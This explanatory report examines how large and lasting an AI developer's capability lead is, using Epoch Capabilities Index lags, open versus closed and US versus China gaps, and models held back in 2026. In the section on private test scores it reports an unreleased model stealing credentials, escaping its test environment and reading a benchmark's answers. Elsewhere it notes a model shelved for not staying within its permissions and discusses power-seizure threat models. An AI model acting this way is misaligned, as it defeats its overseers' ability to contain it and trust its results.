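# How the size and duration of a leading AI developer's advantage affect the concentration of power

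## What is a capability lead, and why might it concentrate power?

A capability lead is the difference between what the leading AI developer's best system can do and what a rival's best system can do at the same time. The leader is a frontier developer, a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In business, a lead works much like a head start in any other technology. It could also concentrate political power, because AI may come to do work that has always needed many people cooperating, such as research, administration, policing and war. A group with much better AI than everyone else might then get its way without anyone else's consent. How likely that is depends partly on how far ahead the leader is and how long it stays ahead.

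Leads are hard to hold because parts of an AI system are easy to copy. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model, so a thief can steal the whole model by copying a file. A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models, can't be copied like this, so a rival has to buy or build its own chips and data centres.

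### Three measures of a lead

One AI developer's lead over another can be measured in capability, time or resources, and these are different quantities. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how rival countries might agree to pause AI, defines the capability gap as G(t) = F(t) − F_B(t), where F is the leader's position on a scale of ability at time t and F_B is the follower's. The time lag, as in "six months ahead", is the number of months since the leader had the follower's current level of ability. A resource gap, as in "ten times the chips", is usually a gap in compute. It affects how fast each developer can advance, and only indirectly the level of ability each has reached.

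The same lag in time can mean a small gap in capability or an enormous one. Gan's scale runs from 0, for an AI that automates the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, so progress accelerates. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the scale and about 3 on the second. Suppose a rival follows the same path three months behind. Over the first 15 months, three months of progress is worth a tenth of the scale on average. When the leader reaches 1, the rival is still three months behind but only halfway up the scale. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate, but on any accelerating path a constant lag produces a widening gap. If progress levels off instead, the gap shrinks, and even a year's lag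 may mean a trivial difference in capability.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo supposed that AI would bring change like that of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He also claimed that a great power of that era could have conquered the world if it had been 30 years ahead of everyone else. At the faster pace, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. This is an argument by analogy, as he said, and it relies on a loose reading of military history, but the conversion from years to months is sound if the speed-up is real.

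Resources are the easiest of the three measures to count, but they can be misread because a large lead in resources may not produce a lasting lead in capability. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of American AI policy, the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion, yet had not gained a durable lead in capability. This is partly because the price of running a model fell 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.

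Compute still matters a good deal for how long a lead lasts. In Gan's calibration, a follower that has less compute than the leader and is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With the same lag but as much compute as the leader, it needs 4.4 months. The weaker follower takes longer than its lag because about four-fifths of its early progress comes from diffusion, the spread of methods from their first holder to others, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month. A follower that starts a distance G behind then catches the stopped leader after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

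### Who is ahead of whom

Most public discussion concerns one company's lead over another. Such leads are rarely uniform. A developer can be ahead in coding but behind in mathematics, for example. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared developers' new models with their outgoing ones and found that developers improve more in the capabilities where they lag. Large gaps were associated more with a weak outgoing model than with an exceptionally strong rival. The data are observational, so they don't establish the cause, but diminishing returns at the top would produce the same pattern.

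A country can have a lead even when no single company does. For example, two American companies might be level with each other but well ahead of any Chinese developer. A national lead matters because of AI's military and economic uses, so the claims made about it are larger. In the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that whoever leads on superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, will have a decisive military advantage. He wrote that a country that falls behind on stealth or hypersonic missiles, by contrast, can make up the difference elsewhere.

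A company may also have far better AI than its own government, but the government has the army, the police and the courts. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats a private company as the least likely kind of project to end up ruling, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force once the danger is clear. This argument depends on the government recognising the danger in time, which it may not do if it relies on the company to tell it what the models can do.

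Finally, insiders can be ahead of the public. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that companies already use some models without releasing them, and that access may narrow further as models become more dangerous. Even if two companies were exactly level, each could keep its best system for a few dozen people, leaving everybody else behind both.

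### What counts as concentrated power

Power is already unequal, so calling its concentration extreme requires a threshold. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. It calls a concentration of power extreme when AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and when the resulting order entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. 80,000 Hours describes it more simply as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. The world is far from that. By 80,000 Hours' figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as one percent.

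The most extreme kind of advantage is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, under which an actor has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor could have this advantage without using it. It might use it to create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level in the world, strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination.

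Decisive strategic advantage and concentrated power can each exist without the other. A general who used AI to seize one mid-sized country would have concentrated power there without being close to dominating the world. A broad alliance of democracies might in principle hold a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else while its citizens kept their votes. Whether a lead puts a handful of people in charge of everything therefore depends on who controls the leading actor as well as how far ahead it is.

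### From a lead to lasting power

The argument that a lead concentrates power has four steps: someone gets ahead, the lead lasts, the leader converts it into economic, military or political power, and that power outlasts the lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the strongest form of this argument the "dominance doctrine" and describes two alternatives. Under the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of superintelligence, so nobody wins. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over a great many jobs but does not overturn the economic or geopolitical order. People who reject the dominance doctrine therefore reject different steps of the argument.

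Some developer is always ahead, and *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, puts the usual gap between leading technology projects and their nearest rivals at a few months to a few years. The argument that a lead concentrates power requires the leader to be far ahead in abilities that matter for power and to control the system it has built. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to the same summary, doubted that the lead would be large enough. He argued that small groups with a new technology normally do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. The dominance doctrine assumes that the leader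 will control its system. If that assumption is false, a bigger lead only means that the leader reaches disaster before its rivals do.

To concentrate power, a lead also has to last. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that rivals rapidly copy and distil AI knowledge, and that the "race" has no finish line at which a temporary leader could secure a permanent advantage. A lead could last, however, if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. If each improvement speeds up the next, the result may be an intelligence explosion, a period in which progress keeps accelerating, and a project that began slightly behind could be far inferior by the time the leader reaches superintelligence. How long a lead lasts also depends largely on the abilities in question. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes tasks on which useful performance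 has a ceiling from tasks on which more is always worth having. Cheaper hardware and better methods eventually bring developers with small budgets up to any ceiling, so the advantage of those who spend more is temporary. On tasks without one, developers who can keep multiplying their compute can stay ahead.

A lead only has to last long enough for the developer to turn it into power, and estimates of how long that takes vary widely. 80,000 Hours describes three routes, which could reinforce one another: seizing control of existing institutions with the help of AI, for instance through automated military forces; growing so rich that those institutions stop mattering; and interfering with other people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. Some of this might happen quickly, but other parts need factories. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that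 military strength will still depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that no single advance in AI will be enough to defeat an opponent whose AI is one step behind. Opponents could also sabotage the leader's project, attack it, or, as Forethought's note on world government suggests, threaten to withhold essential chip-making components until the leader shares its model weights.

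The leader may also share its advantage by selling its AI to customers. KatjaGrace notes that an AI system could surpass the rest of humanity's joint efforts and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because its many copies would be working for different customers. New technology usually spreads this way. The atomic bomb was an exception because the United States did not sell it. Kokotajlo recalls that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. The United States therefore had a clear lead in a weapon for years, but did not use it to take over the world. Readers who commented on KatjaGrace's summary disagreed about whether it could have done so.

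The last step would make the effects of a temporary lead permanent. Rulers have always depended on generals, officials, taxpayers and soldiers, any of whom could withdraw their cooperation. Stead and Hobbs list ways AI might remove that dependence, and 80,000 Hours concludes that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if the economy and army were fully automated. AI systems might even carry on a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. For power to outlast the lead in this way, automation has to be very extensive and in place before rivals or domestic opponents have comparable AI. Otherwise, courts, legislatures, competitors and foreign governments still have the means to resist.

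A leader with enough power could also prevent rivals from catching up at all. In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the winning state uses threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. They add that it is unclear whether such a state could remain internally stable.

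## How far ahead is the leading developer, and how is that measured?

To measure a lead in months, researchers score many models on one scale and work out how long ago the leader reached the follower's level. The most convenient scale for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. The ECI combines results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score per model. The units are arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

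The best score in the world has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year. A slightly older Epoch AI estimate, which starts the faster period in April 2024, gives 15 points a year. At 14 or 15 points a year, a four-month lag is about five points, which would have been a ten-month lag at 6 points a year.

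### How to read a lag off the index

The first step is to plot two lines showing the best scores that the leader and the follower had reached by each date. Both lines rise in steps, because a developer's best score changes only when a better model comes out. The vertical distance between the lines on a given day is the capability gap in points. The horizontal distance is the time lag, which is the number of months between that day and the last day when the leader's best score was no higher than the follower's is now. When Epoch AI compares countries in this way, it treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

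The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model scored 157.3. American models had first passed that score on 5 March, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro raised the American record from 156.2 to 158.6, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the day of its release. By July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the American record to 162.5, which was 5.2 points above Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that gap is also 4.4 months of progress. The two calculations agree because the frontier had been moving at a fairly steady pace.

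The measured lag depends heavily on the date. On 15 July the best Chinese model was still Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with a score of 153.6, and China was just over seven months behind. Kimi K3 cut that lag by almost three months overnight. Epoch's data then showed no better Chinese model through 1 September, so the lag grew by a day each day and reached about six months. An average over many days is therefore more informative than a figure from the week of a big release.

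The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If every other score stays fixed, the lag at release is 5.3 months at the bottom of that range and 2.8 months at the top. A one-month difference between two published estimates may therefore be within the margin of error.

A lag measured this way describes the past. As in Gan's model, a follower may take more or less time than its lag to reach the leader's present level, depending on how much compute it has.

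### The leading companies

According to a count by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. The longest lead since then was just over three months, held by OpenAI's o1.

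The seven-week figure is for individual models and understates how long companies led, because OpenAI replaced its own record-holding model in eight of the 17 changes. Based on the release dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI held first place for about four-fifths of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including three unbroken periods of six to seven months.

Even so, OpenAI was never six months ahead of its nearest rival during the last of those spells. On 28 May 2026, near the end of it, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, which came within a point of GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had passed that level five weeks earlier with GPT-5.5 Pro. A company can stay in front for half a year with a lead of a few weeks if it keeps releasing new models before rivals catch up.

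Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro on 9 June 2026 by 0.8 points, much less than the uncertainty in either score. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower. By 1 September, Claude Fable 5 had held the record for 12 weeks, longer than any model since o1. The table gives each company's best model in Epoch's data on that date and its lag, calculated with the one-point rule.

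| Company | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Lag on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | none |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | about 6 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | about 6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | about 6 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | about 6 months |
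| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | about 7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | about 7 months |

On this measure, two companies were tied at the frontier, about six months ahead of everyone else. The tie matters for the concentration of power because either company could undercut the other's attempt to exploit its position. The table also shows that an American lead over China needn't include every American company. Google, xAI and Meta were no closer to the frontier than their Chinese rivals, although Google's best entry came from its line of smaller models and may understate what the company can do.

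### Open and closed models

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, are mostly fast followers, reaching the leader's earlier level soon afterwards and usually at lower cost. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January.

Those two numbers seem inconsistent, since 8 points is between six and seven months of progress at the current pace. The mismatch comes from how Edwards and Emberson decided that an open model had caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher than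 the closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples.

This test favors the follower, because a model that might be equal counts as having caught up even if it is probably worse. Noisier scores would also shorten the measured lag without any change in the models. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. This stricter figure fits the 8-point gap better, so it is the better one to compare with the company lags above.

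An Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 put the gap at three months and about 7 points, on average, since January 2023, so the gap may have grown a little. Edwards and Emberson suspect their own figure is too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and because closed developers don't always release their best models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of AI models' hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

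The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a web application. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The upper end comes from simulated computer networks. One requires the attacker to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

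DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than the headline range suggests. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 32-step network it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when new. However, a full run on a network cost only $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude Opus model.

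AISI warns against generalising from these tests to any other kind of ability. It also declines to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking skill that it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. A later result hints that they didn't repeat it quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from 16 October 2026 in which Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 leads the open models on a cyber version of the ECI, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so it doesn't establish that the gap has widened since July. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a very different ability, reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

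### The United States and China

American developers built every model that led the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The maximum lag, 14 months, dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. The gap in capability was smaller than that lag suggests, because the best American score had risen by less than three points in that time. At the pace of 2026, the same lag would amount to about 16 points.

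Epoch's series stops in December 2025, but the same method can be applied to its later scores. These show a lag that moved between about four and eight months from January to September 2026, as Chinese companies released new models, with no clear trend. This agrees with Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which concluded in April that the gap had stayed roughly constant. The newsletter also quotes Tang Jie, a founder and the chief scientist of Z.ai, who suggested that the gap might actually be widening. He is unusually well placed to judge, and has no obvious commercial reason to say that Chinese developers are falling behind.

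The gap between open and closed models and the gap between American and Chinese models measure nearly the same thing, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The two similar lags are therefore not independent confirmation of each other.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated a DeepSeek model in May 2026. An online discussion of the subject was headed *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One commenter took the result to mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks and that the model was weaker on tasks held back from developers. The same commenter also offered a less charitable reading, in which an American agency finds American models best on tests that only the American government can run. Private tests are a good defence against tuning, but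 outsiders cannot check the results.

By contrast, the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed, according to State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* An earlier edition had already found that the American lead in quality had disappeared, according to Scientific American, after a gap of nearly 20 percentage points on one benchmark in 2023. The State of AI page adds that Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, a public leaderboard, but that none had taken first place and held it.

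### Why the measures disagree

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 lagged range from 3.4 to about seven months, depending on the measure. It was four months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks and almost seven on the 32-step network. On the ECI, it was about seven months behind at release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Despite that short lag, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, well below the best closed model's 60.

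Some of the disagreement comes from saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it reported 97.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 96.4 percent for OpenAI's o1. Even a much better model could have beaten R1 by no more than 2.7 points. Saturation doesn't explain all of the disagreement, however, because R1 also scored slightly higher than o1 on a programming benchmark where both scored about 49 percent. Over the wider set of tests in the ECI, o1 scores three points higher than R1.

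A developer can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, by training on similar problems or by choosing whichever version scores best, and the gain doesn't fully carry over to other work. Closed developers can do this too, but Edwards and Emberson think that open developers do it more aggressively, which would explain their weaker results on private tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 makes a similar complaint about Kimi K3, arguing that it had not caught up even though its headline results looked level with those of American models released between 7 and 49 days earlier. The 4.4-month lag on the ECI supports this view.

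The measured lead also depends on which models are tested. OpenAI sells more expensive "Pro" versions of its models, which set many of the ECI's recent records. Excluding them reduces Kimi K3's lag at release from 4.4 months to 2.8. ECI scores also change as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in Epoch's May 2026 data and 10.7 points ahead in the September data. At 14 points a year, that revision adds about two and a half months to the measured lead.

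Leaderboards based on people's votes tend to understate the gaps between models. On LMArena, users compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, but for everyday questions both answers may be good. Epoch AI notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), those two models are four points apart, which is about three and a half months of progress. Such leaderboards are useful for choosing a chatbot, but they are poor evidence of whether one country could out-research another.

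An average across many abilities can hide a large lead in one of them or suggest a lead where none exists. General benchmarks only partly cover the abilities that would matter most for power, such as hacking, weapons design and AI research. Software engineering is the best measured of the relevant skills. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every four months. If so, a developer six months behind the leader has models that can complete tasks only about a third as long. That difference could be small or decisive depending on the work, because last year's model is good enough for many short jobs, but a research project that takes weeks may be possible only for the leader.

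## Can a developer be further ahead than the public record shows?

Public scores for a model usually start on the day of its release, when outsiders can first test it. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for months. A developer can also sell a restricted version and keep the full abilities for a few approved customers, or never release the model at all. In any of these cases, the developer's best system may be better than anything in Epoch AI's data.

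A developer's lead over rivals isn't necessarily larger than the public record shows, because rivals hold models back too. Suppose a follower releases a model that matches one the leader released L months earlier. If the leader kept its model private for p months before release and the follower kept its own private for q months, the follower's true lag is L + p − q. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind GPT-5.4 Pro on the day Kimi K3 came out. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had finished its model three months before release and Moonshot only one month before, the true lag would have been 6.4 months. If the two delays had been equal, it would have been 4.4 months, the same as the public figure.

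The public has no private models, so it lags behind a developer by all of p. Government overseers lag by the same amount unless the developer gives them early access. At 14 ECI points a year, six months of private use would put insiders about 7 points ahead of everyone else, more than the 5.4-point gap between Anthropic's and Google's best public models in September 2026.

### Models held back in 2026

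Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but did not put it on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first time the company had published a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic held the model back mainly because of its hacking skill. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* credits Mythos Preview with finding thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to the software's makers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other large companies, and to more than 40 further organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

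The public waited about two months for comparable general abilities, until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the line of models that includes Fable 5 to offer Mythos-level abilities with safeguards that block or limit help in risky areas. OpenAI caught up sooner in hacking. Its GPT-5.5 was part of the jump that AISI saw in April, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was probably a matter of weeks. On the ECI, meanwhile, OpenAI held the record throughout April and May, when only Anthropic's partners could use its strongest model.

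The restricted and public versions have since become nearly the same product for most purposes. Claude Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, and Claude Fable 5.2, the public one, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a set of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos. Vetted organisations have a real advantage only in areas where the safeguards intervene, mainly hacking and some biology.

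OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the model reaching the "critical" level for hacking in its own safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal, according to the definition quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that on 1 September OpenAI officials described Astra as significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best public model. The same day, Fried's (2026) *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* reported that the company planned a broad release but was reserving the model's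 full power for a limited group of testers.

Astra reached a first set of customers on 3 September, and OpenAI promised wider access within days. The public waited about four weeks after OpenAI first disclosed the model's strength, and then got a version without its strongest hacking skills. OpenAI probably didn't have those skills to itself for long. Anthropic lists a score of 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a test of hacking scenarios, next to 61.7 percent for its own restricted Mythos 5.1. The two scores come from different tasks, so they don't show who was ahead, but both companies clearly had strong hacking models. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that open-weight models already had similar capabilities, but that is hard to accept given the lag AISI had measured the month before.

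The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) records that OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on 18 November, about seven weeks after that report. If GPT-6.2 is at least as capable as the shelved model, as its number suggests, holding back GPT-6.1 put insiders ahead of the public by no more than a couple of months.

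The last case concerns mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased GPT model, according to Huxiu's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate over unreleased models. OpenAI had the ability before it published the manuscripts. It had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that after an upgrade to a stronger model, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread.

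Anthropic showed a comparable ability less than seven weeks after the manuscripts appeared. On 20 November one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, obtained with an unreleased version of Claude. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of Valiant's conjecture, a question about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since 1979. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Anthropic published about six hours before OpenAI and acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked its proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that three independently written proof-checking programs had accepted Anthropic's proof.

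The two companies published six hours apart, but OpenAI may have finished its proof some time before publishing it. Still, it would be surprising if either company had a long lead in mathematics when both had solved the same long-standing problem by the same day. The public was further behind, since Axios still described OpenAI's mathematics model as unreleased on 24 November, seven weeks after the manuscripts came out.

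### How large is the hidden gap?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) contains the boldest public claim about internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't quantify the gap. The mathematical results support the claim for mathematics, but proofs are unusually easy to check, and developers can train models especially well on tasks whose answers they can check.

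A public model may be able to produce even a striking result credited to a private one. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI credited an internal system with disproving an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. A mathematician then got the public GPT-5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that OpenAI's announcement lacked a control, because without trying earlier models on the same problem, nobody could tell whether the new one was more capable or had just had more attempts at more problems. The objection is fair, but reproducing a disproof is easier than finding one because the person asking already knows that the conjecture is false.

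Private test scores can also mislead the developer. People inside Anthropic told reporters that an unreleased model had stolen login credentials, broken out of its isolated test environment and read the answers to a difficult benchmark. A score obtained this way is evidence of hacking skill, but it doesn't measure what the benchmark was meant to test.

A developer may also hold a model back for reasons other than dangerous capabilities. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found that it was better than the previous version, but by less than it should have been given its size and cost. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* cited this in January 2025 and proposed that OpenAI already had GPT-5 and was getting more value from using it internally than it would from selling it. The article described the theory as pure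 speculation. OpenAI released a model named GPT-5 seven months later.

Sometimes the delay is the time needed to finish a product. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reported that the company did not expect the improvements behind it to reach commercial models for several more months. The model was still unreleased some time later, and OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek explained in The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* that public releases now need a high level of polish. Months of private use therefore seem fairly normal at the frontier and don't by themselves point to a breakthrough.

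### Does holding a model back prolong the lead?

Keeping a model private should slow followers to some extent, because they can't distil a model without access to its outputs. They have to use older public models or do the research themselves.

This protection is incomplete because anyone who can buy Claude Fable 5.2 can collect its answers on most subjects, and those answers come from the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic is mostly withholding the restricted skills from imitators. Google, itself a frontier developer, was also a launch partner for Mythos Preview, although Project Glasswing was for defensive security work. Rivals also learn from published results, such as proofs, which problems a model can solve and that they are worth trying.

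According to Huxiu, one idea inside OpenAI is a more thorough arrangement: the company would stop releasing models and offer them only through Codex, its coding product. That could limit what customers do with the models, which would make misuse harder and might narrow the range of outputs that an imitator could collect. Customers would still see the outputs, though, and no arrangement of this kind stops a rival with enough compute and good researchers from developing the same capabilities independently, as the two proofs of Valiant's conjecture suggest.

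Holding back a model also costs money. The insiders in Huxiu's account point out that AI companies compete on the pace of their releases, so a company that delays loses customers to rivals. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about this in September, when it was struggling to win business customers from Anthropic (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). A company might accept the loss if it were confident that its private model would speed up its own research enough to justify it.

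The developer also loses feedback, because its employees use a model in fewer ways than millions of customers do and so find fewer of its faults. A restricted release recovers some of this feedback. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, which costs $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Spent entirely on output, the full $100 million would pay for 800 billion tokens, giving Anthropic a lot of usage to learn from.

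Finally, a model that is too risky to release may also be too risky to use freely inside the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A developer that limits internal use because of these risks gains less from its private lead than the model's abilities would allow.

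### Who would know about an internal lead?

In November 2026 OpenAI released some of the data that outsiders would need. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports internal measurements of perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that comes next at position i, the log-perplexity over N tokens is −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and lower is better. GPT-4's log-perplexity was about 0.91, and the groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, that is like going from a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens to a choice among 2.1. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7.

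These figures help show how far OpenAI has moved beyond its own older models, but not how far it is ahead of Anthropic or Google. OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal code, which its rivals don't have, and other developers use different data. Reasoning at length before answering also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that other companies' figures weren't available because developers usually treat them as trade secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

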